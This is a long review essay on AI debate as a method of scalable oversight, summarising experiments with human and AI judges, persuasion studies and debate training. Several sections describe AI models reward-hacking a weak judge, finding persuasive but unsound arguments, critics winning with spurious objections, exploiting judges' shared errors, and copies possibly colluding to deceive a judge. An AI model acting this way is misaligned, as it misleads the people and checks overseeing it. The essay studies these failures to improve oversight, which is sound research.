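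*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison with debate. In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. It was meant to be a worst case of ordinary training from human ratings, in which one system tries to satisfy a person who can't tell whether it is right.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* acknowledges that consultancy is a weak baseline. A judge who believed every consultant would do no better than chance. The judge also hears only one side, and nobody rebuts the consultant. Double consultancy separates the effects of these two differences from debate by giving the judge a consultant for each answer, with neither responding to the other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an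 AI judge was right on 56.7% of the harder questions after a single consultancy, 62.0% after a double consultancy and 65.7% after a debate, so more than half of debate's advantage over single consultancy came from hearing both sides. On the easier questions, the scores were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%, so nearly all of the advantage came from hearing both sides.

### Quotations from a story the judge has not read

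The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long passage to argue for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Reading one argument for each answer did not help judges who hadn't read the whole passage. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

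Michael and colleagues had more success with practised debaters and longer exchanges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only the question, two answers and what the debaters wrote. The software highlighted any words copied from the story, so the judge knew which quotations were genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop.

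Judges were right in 130 of 154 debates (84%) and 71 of 96 consultancies (74%). When the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer, and judges were right more often in those cases (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of the model, and chose the most persuasive of the 16 drafts it wrote of each argument. They trained 30 people as judges and kept the best 21. These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

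Verified quotations give the judge facts that neither debater can dispute, as arithmetic does in the bat-and-ball problem. The judge needs them because nobody can work out what happens in a story by logic alone. Suppose the question is whether a captain knew that her ship was damaged. One debater quotes a line in which she smiles at the gauges. The other quotes the line before it, in which she reads the damage report and tells the engineer to keep quiet. The judge can see which answer fits better without trusting either debater or knowing the rest of the plot. The dishonest debater can quote selectively, but the opponent has read the same story and can quote what is missing. In the debates between people, debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

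The questions are close to intellective tasks, because the judge and the debaters accept the same text as the authority, and anyone who reads well can recognise the right answer once they see the relevant lines. The debaters' advantage was also limited. They had read something the judge hadn't, but nothing suggests that they reasoned about it in ways the judge couldn't follow. Michael and colleagues say it isn't clear that their result would extend to larger gaps in knowledge or to gaps in reasoning skill.

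They also examined why 24 debates ended in a wrong verdict, sometimes for more than one reason. In 11, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 9, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 7 the dishonest debater appealed to one of the judge's mistaken intuitions. Only the last two are failures to recognise a correct argument. In the consultancies, the most common problem (13 of 25) was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote it. Much of debate's advantage in these experiments may therefore come from showing the judge better evidence, and less of it from the judge weighing arguments more skilfully.

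### Sources the judge cannot open

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) removed the verified text and chose a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4o, cited web pages, some of which contained misinformation. The judges could question the debaters but could not open the pages.

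| | Before | After debate | Before | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was clear only for the mainstream group, since the 4.7-point difference among the sceptics could be due to chance. The design of the comparison also favours debate, because everyone who judged debates had already judged consultancies, and Rahman and colleagues had picked these 51 people from the original 68 for their thoughtful engagement. The two sets of judges started with similar accuracy, so the selected judges didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

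The consultancies show how well people judge a single argument against their own view. When the consultant contradicted a judge's first answer and was right, the judge switched in 62 of 83 cases (75%). When the consultant was dishonest and the judge's first answer was correct, the judge still switched in 71 of 140 cases (51%). These rates correspond to a *d′* of about 0.65, similar to that in the 2016 experiments on logic problems. Some of the difference between them may reflect what the judges already knew, because those who started with the right answer probably had better reasons for it.

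### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues, whose October 2026 results were mentioned earlier, chose subjects that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. They analysed 507 decisions by people recruited online, across five experiments. Each person first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that they haven't. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. Each person then chose between two more specific statements, went through a debate or consultancy of three short rounds with Claude Opus 4.5, and chose between the specific statements again. The instructions told people not to look anything up.

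One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for research and gave up when supersonic flight proved unworkable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Judges can settle this at once if they remember Concorde, but otherwise they have to choose between two confident accounts.

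Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

| | Right at first | Of those, changed to wrong | Wrong at first | Of those, changed to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 92 people | 38 | 4 (11%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| Consultancy, 80 people | 41 | 18 (44%) | 39 | 16 (41%) |

People who heard a consultant changed their minds about equally often whether they were right or wrong at first. Among people who read a debate, those who were wrong at first were over three times as likely to change their minds as those who were right. The debate judges must therefore have responded to something connected with the truth, rather than just becoming less sure of their answers.

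But 57.6% is close to the 50% that guessing would give. The judges got 53 of 92 verdicts right, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The 16-point gain looks large partly because these judges started below chance. Guessing after the debate would have raised their accuracy by nearly 9 points on average.

In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone. Including them gives a steadier estimate. Of the 324 people in the combined sample, 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. The result after the debate is clearly better than guessing, but these judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

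The rules made the judges' task easier. A debater defending a false statement also had to defend the false general belief behind it, such as that nobody had ever developed reliable supersonic aircraft. Without that rule, the debater could have conceded the belief and looked for a stronger argument. But Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them, so a few judges may have been marked wrong when they were right.

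Even with these rules, people who began with the false general belief remained below chance in every experiment. In the main debate experiment, debate raised the number of them who were right from 9 of 45 (20%) to 20 of 45 (44%).

Like the classroom studies, which gave people a second puzzle, another experiment tested whether judges had learned something they could use elsewhere. After the debate, 89 people answered a different question on the same broad topic. Someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. The judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the earlier question, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Carro and colleagues take the closeness of 58.4% to 57.6% as a sign that the benefit transfers. Given their margin of error, however, either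 figure could be more than ten points higher than the other, so the experiment doesn't establish whether it does.

Judges' confidence was a useful signal after debates. Those who rated it at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. After consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. Developers could perhaps use only the confident verdicts from debates, although that would leave out many of the questions on which people most need help.

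### How much depends on what the judge can check

| Experiment | What the judge could check | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations from the story | Close to guessing | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Quotations from the story | Close to guessing | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations from the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
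| Rahman and colleagues | Only what they already knew | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Only what they already knew | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% |

Besides checkable quotations, other differences between these experiments could each explain part of the drop. The judges in the first three rows had practised, and Khan and colleagues had dismissed their weaker judges. Most of Carro's participants judged only one debate, between AI systems run by strangers. The judges of debates about science-fiction stories also had no earlier opinion to give up.

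*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* offers a better-controlled comparison, though with AI judges, because it tested the same judges on questions with and without a hidden article. When the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though judges did better still when they read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden and the questions were about subjects like mathematics, logic and science, debate helped one of the weaker judges slightly, made no clear difference to a second and made a third worse. The judge that was the same model as the debaters also did worse with debate than when it answered alone.

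In the study, advisers could also choose which answer to defend, as they normally would outside an experiment. Judges then believed a lone adviser about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice but slightly worse at accepting a right one. Adding an opponent is therefore worthwhile mainly if the adviser is often wrong or its mistakes are serious.

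### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues got their best human result by combining verdicts. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards, so the members never met. Simple majority votes were right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

The majority-wins formula predicts most of this. For three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time, it gives 62.8%, almost exactly what the simple majorities achieved. By the same formula, a majority would need about 89 independent judges to be right 95% of the time.

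Real judges share mistakes, so even a large panel might never reach the right verdict. After the debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members had started with the true general belief, but 41.7% of the time where most had started with the false one. Confidence weighting raised the lower figure only to 44.4%, and adding more people who started with the false belief would probably make the verdict worse. A developer choosing a panel for a question that nobody can answer wouldn't know whether most of its members had started with the true belief or the false one.

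Letting judges talk to each other did not make them more accurate. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. 80 of them were right before the discussion and 79 were right after it, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. On the Linda puzzle, a similar amount of conversation had spread the right answer to most people. People judging debates about supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules wanted the right answer just as much, but the group members who had it could only repeat what a debater had said.

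Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges whose instructions gave each judge a true or false general belief. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, a lone judge given the true belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge given the false belief abandoned a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. Correct minorities also abandoned their answers more often than wrong ones in panels of seven. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and they come from copies of one model, so they are weak evidence about people. In panels that mixed different models and personas, wrong minorities abandoned their answers more often than correct ones. Requiring uniform panels to agree caused a statistically significant drop in their accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%. If the same happens with people, developers would do better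 to collect separate votes than to ask for a consensus.

### Checking a claim or taking someone's word

A judge can check a critic's remark or accept it as testimony. If a critic says that a program fails when its input is an empty list, one judge might work through the program with an empty list, while another might simply record that the critic found an error. Both reach the same verdict when the critic is right, but only the judge who checks has a chance of noticing when the critic is wrong. Sperber makes a similar distinction between vigilance towards the content of a message and vigilance towards its source.

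Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for this difference in AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model, the proposer, wrote an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the entire problem and the answer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own answer with no critic.

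They scored judges by macro-F1, because accuracy would flatter a judge who approved everything. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, that judge has an accuracy of 70%. F1 is calculated separately for correct and incorrect answers:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}.$$

The indiscriminate judge gets 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.41.

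| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Critic better than the judge alone? | Judge checked the answer: without critic, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | Yes | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | Yes | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | Yes | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | No | 82%, 31% |
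| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | Hardly | 67%, 53% |

The last column counts only correct verdicts. The critic helped in three of the five pairings, though in the first the gain was 7.3 points rather than 14.0 when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less when it had a critic to rely on. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have approved. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a better critic and a judge who verifies what the critic says.

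The evidence for the first requirement is stronger than the evidence for the second. Three pairings met both requirements and the other two met neither, so the results can't show whether checking matters separately. The records of the judges' reasoning suggest that they did check, but their scores can't confirm it. In the successful pairings, those scores came within three points of the critics' own, as they would have if the judges had simply copied the critics.

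Copying could work here because the critic was free to agree with the answer, so its opinion was informative. In the debates that Rahman, Carro and their colleagues used, each debater defended an assigned answer, so a judge who took the debaters' word could not choose between them. Checking would also matter more if the critic had learned to win, because its opinion would then be a poor guide to what it had found.

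In Elasky and colleagues' study, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no difference. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also found that extra rounds had no significant effect. These results are a problem for the view that AI debate works like group discussion, because Mercier attributes the benefit of discussion to the back and forth. But the judges in both studies were AI models, and people may need several rounds to find out what they have misunderstood. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came from judges who had stopped after one round.

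### Why AI judges cannot confirm the theory

Mercier and Sperber attribute people's skill at evaluating arguments to evolution, but an AI model learned to judge arguments from human writing and from whatever its developers rewarded. How well the model judges is therefore not evidence about how people acquired the skill. If it judges well, the skill can arise in another way, which is consistent with the theory, and if it judges badly, its training failed to produce the skill.

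The experiments give little reason to rely on a model as a stand-in for human judges, even though it might have absorbed people's habits of judgment from what they write. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge, and it reached the same verdict as that person on 66.1% of debates. Given how often each was right, they would have agreed on about 61% if their verdicts had otherwise been unrelated. Some models also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to the arguments. In Carro and colleagues' tests, the small model Gemma-3-4B judged 67.7% of debates correctly when the correct side's argument came first, and 27.3% when the same argument came second.

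## Arguers trained to persuade, 2021 to 2026

None of the people in these experiments judged a debater that had been trained on thousands of human verdicts. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect that they would judge such a debater poorly. In his second comment on Ngo's post, he imagined an AI that writes sentences for a person to rate from 1 to 100 and learns to write whatever gets the highest rating.

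Like Sperber, Yudkowsky thinks that persuaders and listeners evolved in an arms race. But an arms race only makes listeners about as good as they need to be against the persuaders they meet, and until now those have been other people. An AI can search through far more arguments than a person could, including kinds that nobody has tried. Yudkowsky expects that if it searches hard enough, it will find some that convince people without being sound.

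He compares this to an early search engine that looked for omelet recipes by counting how often a page used the word "omelet". This worked until advertisers learned the rule and filled their pages with the word, after which the top results had no recipes. Frequent use of the word had been a good sign of a recipe only because nobody had yet written pages to exploit the rule.

Yudkowsky also gives a numerical version. Let *V* be the true quality of an argument, *U* the rating a person gives it, and *D* the error in the rating, so that *U* = *V* + *D*. If quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve centred on zero, the expected quality of an argument with rating *u* is

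$$E[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_D^2}\,u,$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_D^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, an argument rated 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the variance of the error is ten times larger, an argument rated 11 has an expected quality of only 1, and the other 10 points are error.

In this version, searching harder still helps a little, because a higher rating always means a higher expected quality. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs a further assumption, that ratings are much less reliable for some kinds of argument than for others. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 for all arguments. The error also has a variance of 1 for 99% of them, but a variance of 100 for the other 1%, which are strange in some way. An argument rated 3 is almost certainly ordinary, with an expected quality of about 1.5, while one rated 10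 is almost certainly strange, with an expected quality of about 0.1. Someone who kept searching for higher ratings would find better arguments for a while and then much worse ones.

The objection challenges claim (4) but not claim (2) as it applies to arguments between people. How much it matters depends on whether human judgment has weak spots like these and how much searching it takes to find them.

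### Two replies

Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky and took the argument as a reason to work on debate. He hoped that debate would let people reliably judge more complex arguments than they can now, and that it would break down only after it had helped researchers find a better method. He said he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified. Another commenter suggested that people could judge each step of an argument without seeing the others, as in a mathematical proof, which would leave a persuader few ways to sway them. But someone would still have to find the faulty step, which nobody can do when the argument is obfuscated.

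The other reply comes from the original case for debate, which is that the liar's opponent can search just as hard for the flaw in the argument. In Yudkowsky's terms, an opponent who exposes errors brings the rating closer to the true quality. If the variance of the error started at ten times the variance of the quality, and objections cut it until the two were equal, an argument still rated 3 would have an expected quality of 1.5 instead of about 0.27.

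An opponent can correct an error only if it can explain the error and the explanation persuades the judge to give it up. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* assumes that an explanation always exists. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about whether the judge would be persuaded. They asked whether any argument from the opponent could change the judge's mind if the first debater opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. The opponent is also looking for whatever will convince the judge, so its objections can be misleading too.

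### Persuasion with nobody to object

Experiments in which an AI argues unopposed show how people cope without that protection. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Three exchanges reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Mercier would expect this when someone answers people's actual objections. But the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory, so the study tested only half of claim (2), that people accept good arguments.

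In a 2026 study by Costello and others, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. GPT-4o increased belief about as effectively as it reduced it. This counts against claim (2), because people who move equally far in both directions are not distinguishing sound arguments from unsound ones.

Two other results from the same study are more encouraging. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. And when people who had come to believe a conspiracy theory then had a corrective conversation, they stopped believing it. So people did respond to accurate information when they were given it, and in a debate, providing it would be the opponent's job.

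Kobi Hackenburg and others studied political persuasion in 2025 with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Models were most persuasive when their messages contained many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

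This doesn't mean that people prefer falsehoods, since a model pushed to produce more facts may just run out of true ones. But people gave the models credit for facts they couldn't check during the conversation, which is where Sperber's account of vigilance would predict mistakes. For claim (2), the study suggests that people judge an argument less reliably the more it relies on unfamiliar facts, and that training for persuasion makes arguments rely on such facts more.

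An arguer doesn't need to be a skilled persuader to mislead AI judges, which would give most of the verdicts in practice. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested whether 14 models would reject wrong answers. Adding a plain explanation in favour of the wrong answer reduced the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points on average, and adding a deliberately persuasive one reduced it by 12.5.

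### An opponent who does not respond

In Liu and colleagues' debates about detective stories, manipulative rhetoric moved people's verdicts by 8.6 points even though the debater using it had an opponent. This is weak evidence that an opponent doesn't help, because the opponent had no chance to point out the rhetoric. The researchers made each manipulated debate by rewriting one side's speeches in a plain debate, for instance by making them longer or filling them with jargon, and left the other side's unchanged. The opponent was therefore answering a speech that the judge never saw. The researchers also kept only debates in which the rewriting had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

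The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric when nobody comments on it. The effect may be smaller in a debate with an alert opponent. It may be larger when a debater has trained on human verdicts, because the model that wrote this rhetoric worked from instructions alone.

Rhetoric that works equally well for both sides should roughly cancel out once both use it. But it could help the liar more, perhaps because the honest debater has better things to say. If only the liar used rhetoric this effective, an honest debater's win rate would fall from 55% to about 46%. In Irving and Askell's simplified picture of training, that drop is enough to make lying the better strategy.

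### Debaters trained against a judge

Anthropic (2023) described an early attempt to train debaters by having a model argue against itself before a judge trained on questions with known answers. According to Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, this did not significantly improve accuracy. They had more success a year later in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

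In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model to debate questions about stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on people's verdicts from earlier experiments, could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Khan and colleagues had already found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but they had selected persuasive arguments without training the debaters.

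Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, who became more convincing too but did not make the judge more accurate. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while trained consultants quoted fewer and repeated themselves more. With a different AI judge, the debaters' ranking stayed nearly the same (a correlation of 0.98). The consultants' ranking carried over much less well (0.51), apparently because they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

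Yet the judge did just as well when each debater spoke only once and neither could rebut the other. The opponent may therefore have helped during training rather than by exposing flaws in the debate itself. A debater trained against an opponent has less to gain from making an unsupported claim, because it looks weak beside a well-supported one.

Some evidence suggests that models are also less convincing when they argue for something they don't believe, though what they believe may be false. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, then had them debate before an AI judge. The models won more often when defending their own view. However, another AI judge rated their arguments against their own view as better written, and models that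 knew the judge's leanings tended to pick the side the judge would like.

### Testing the search directly

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, came close to testing Yudkowsky's argument as he stated it. In 2026 it had a model write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and had a weaker model score them. Choosing the highest-scoring of *n* solutions is a simple kind of search, and a larger *n* means a more extensive search.

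On programming problems, searching harder produced solutions that convinced the judge more often but were correct less often. On a set of visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so searching harder doesn't always lower accuracy when the judge is weak. When a critic commented on each programming solution before the judge scored it, accuracy no longer declined. Choosing the most damaging of several criticisms made almost no further difference.

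In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) applied much more pressure by training a model. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge does the scoring. Alice, the model in training, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model that never changed voted eight times on whether her answer was right. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob, another copy of the same model, criticised her solution before the vote, and his reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version that rewarded Alice for being right.

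| What Alice's reward depended on | Peak accuracy | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| The judge, after hearing Bob | 74.7% | Accuracy held up |
| The correct answer | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Bob's criticism recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points that separated the judge alone from the correct answers, or 45%. Kenton and colleagues think the last column matters more. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train for too long.

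The first row matches Yudkowsky's prediction, with an AI in place of the person. Another result also supports his prediction. Training on fewer problems reduced Alice's mathematical skill on new problems more than it reduced her ability to convince the judge. This may be because the judge has the same weakness from one problem to the next, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted it. In early trials Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored length. A limit of 150 words or fewer fixed this but made it harder for him to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues believe that, without restrictions of this kind, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. Developers can easily notice a critic that nearly always wins, but they might never detect one that misleads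 the judge only on the hardest questions, if they don't know the answers themselves.

Instructions had little effect on how Bob and Alice behaved after training. The researchers told one version of Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real errors, but after training he found fault as readily as a version told to attack. They also told Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned to ignore this instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

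Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of another team, which trained debaters on easier mathematics problems at around the same time. The solver's answers became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. A judge who has become far too strict can still provide a useful training signal, as long as correct answers are accepted more often than wrong ones. If a critic gets the judge to reject 80% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones, for example, a correct answer is still four times as likely to be accepted, so training still rewards the solver for accuracy. But the verdicts themselves would be a poor guide to which answers are correct.

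### A growing gap in ability

If AI systems keep improving, the gap between debater and judge will grow. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what this does to several kinds of oversight, using AI models of varying ability on both sides. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that an overseer with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ is

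$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

The study rated each model's general ability and its skill in each role, then measured how skill depends on ability. In debate, where the judge is the overseer, judges with more general ability did better, but debaters with more general ability did no better against the same judge. One would hope for this result when the debaters are equally able, because the honest debater improves along with the dishonest one.

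Engels and colleagues then calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer ten times for every time they preferred the weaker's. They allowed oversight to proceed in stages, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Debate succeeded 51.7% of the time. The other three methods, which included looking for sabotage in computer code, succeeded between 9% and 14% of the time. All four rates were lower for stronger systems.

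The comparison favors debate, because a judge who chooses between two sides by coin toss will be right half the time. The main result about debaters and judges also comes from factual questions that models could answer from memory. Two other sets of questions, on reading comprehension and logic, gave similar results, but on a fourth set more capable judges did hardly any better. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters actually oppose each other. Two copies of an advanced model might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case the honest debater's improvement would offer no protection.

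### Errors that judges share

A debater that has learned one judge's weaknesses might fail to persuade another. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges could be better than one judge's verdict. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata developed the idea in a 2026 paper, where they call for solutions to "judge hacking". As Carro and colleagues summarise it, systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries might reduce the risk.

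A jury's diversity matters more than its size, since adding judges makes the verdict worse when the same argument fools most of them. A jury whose members have different weaknesses is harder to fool, because the debater needs one argument that works on most of them.

Voting improved people's accuracy in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, but the researchers assigned the statements that debaters had to defend. They acknowledge that the experiments measure how juries do on average. Voudouris and two co-authors consider the worst case crucial, in which a debater could steer towards claims that juries get wrong.

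In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that AI systems can solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways. This makes it hard to choose a diverse jury in advance. People have learned from years of dealing with human liars which of their acquaintances are gullible about what, but they have no such experience with arguments that an AI has found by searching.

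### What the opponent contributes

In the experiments by Arcadia Alignment and by Kenton and colleagues, the same judge gave verdicts with and without a critic. Accuracy held up with the critic and fell without one, so the difference came from the critic rather than the judge's own skill. Research on people also suggests that an opponent matters. An AI arguing alone could strengthen or weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and the judges that Carro and colleagues recruited benefited from a debate but not from a single adviser.

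The evidence is less clear on what kind of opponent is needed. Arcadia Alignment found that a critic that simply followed instructions worked about as well as a carefully selected one. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, critics that didn't train alongside Alice were no better than no critic. Perhaps an ordinary critic is enough against a search through 20 solutions, but not against a model that has a whole training run to learn how to get past it.

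The judge's skill still limits what an opponent can achieve. Kenton and colleagues trained one version of Bob using the correct answers, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he made only slow progress. When they prevented the judge from reasoning at length, its verdicts deteriorated faster and Bob learned to bluff. Letting Alice reply to him restored much of the accuracy she had lost.

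For the argumentative theory, this means that much of the credit for good judgments belongs to the other speaker rather than the listener. Mercier and Sperber attribute good results to an exchange of arguments, and never claimed that people judge well in isolation. But those who cite the theory in support of debate tend to emphasise how well people evaluate what they hear. In the training experiments, the judges were AI models, most of the problems had checkable answers, and judges without a critic often became less reliable as the search for convincing answers went on.
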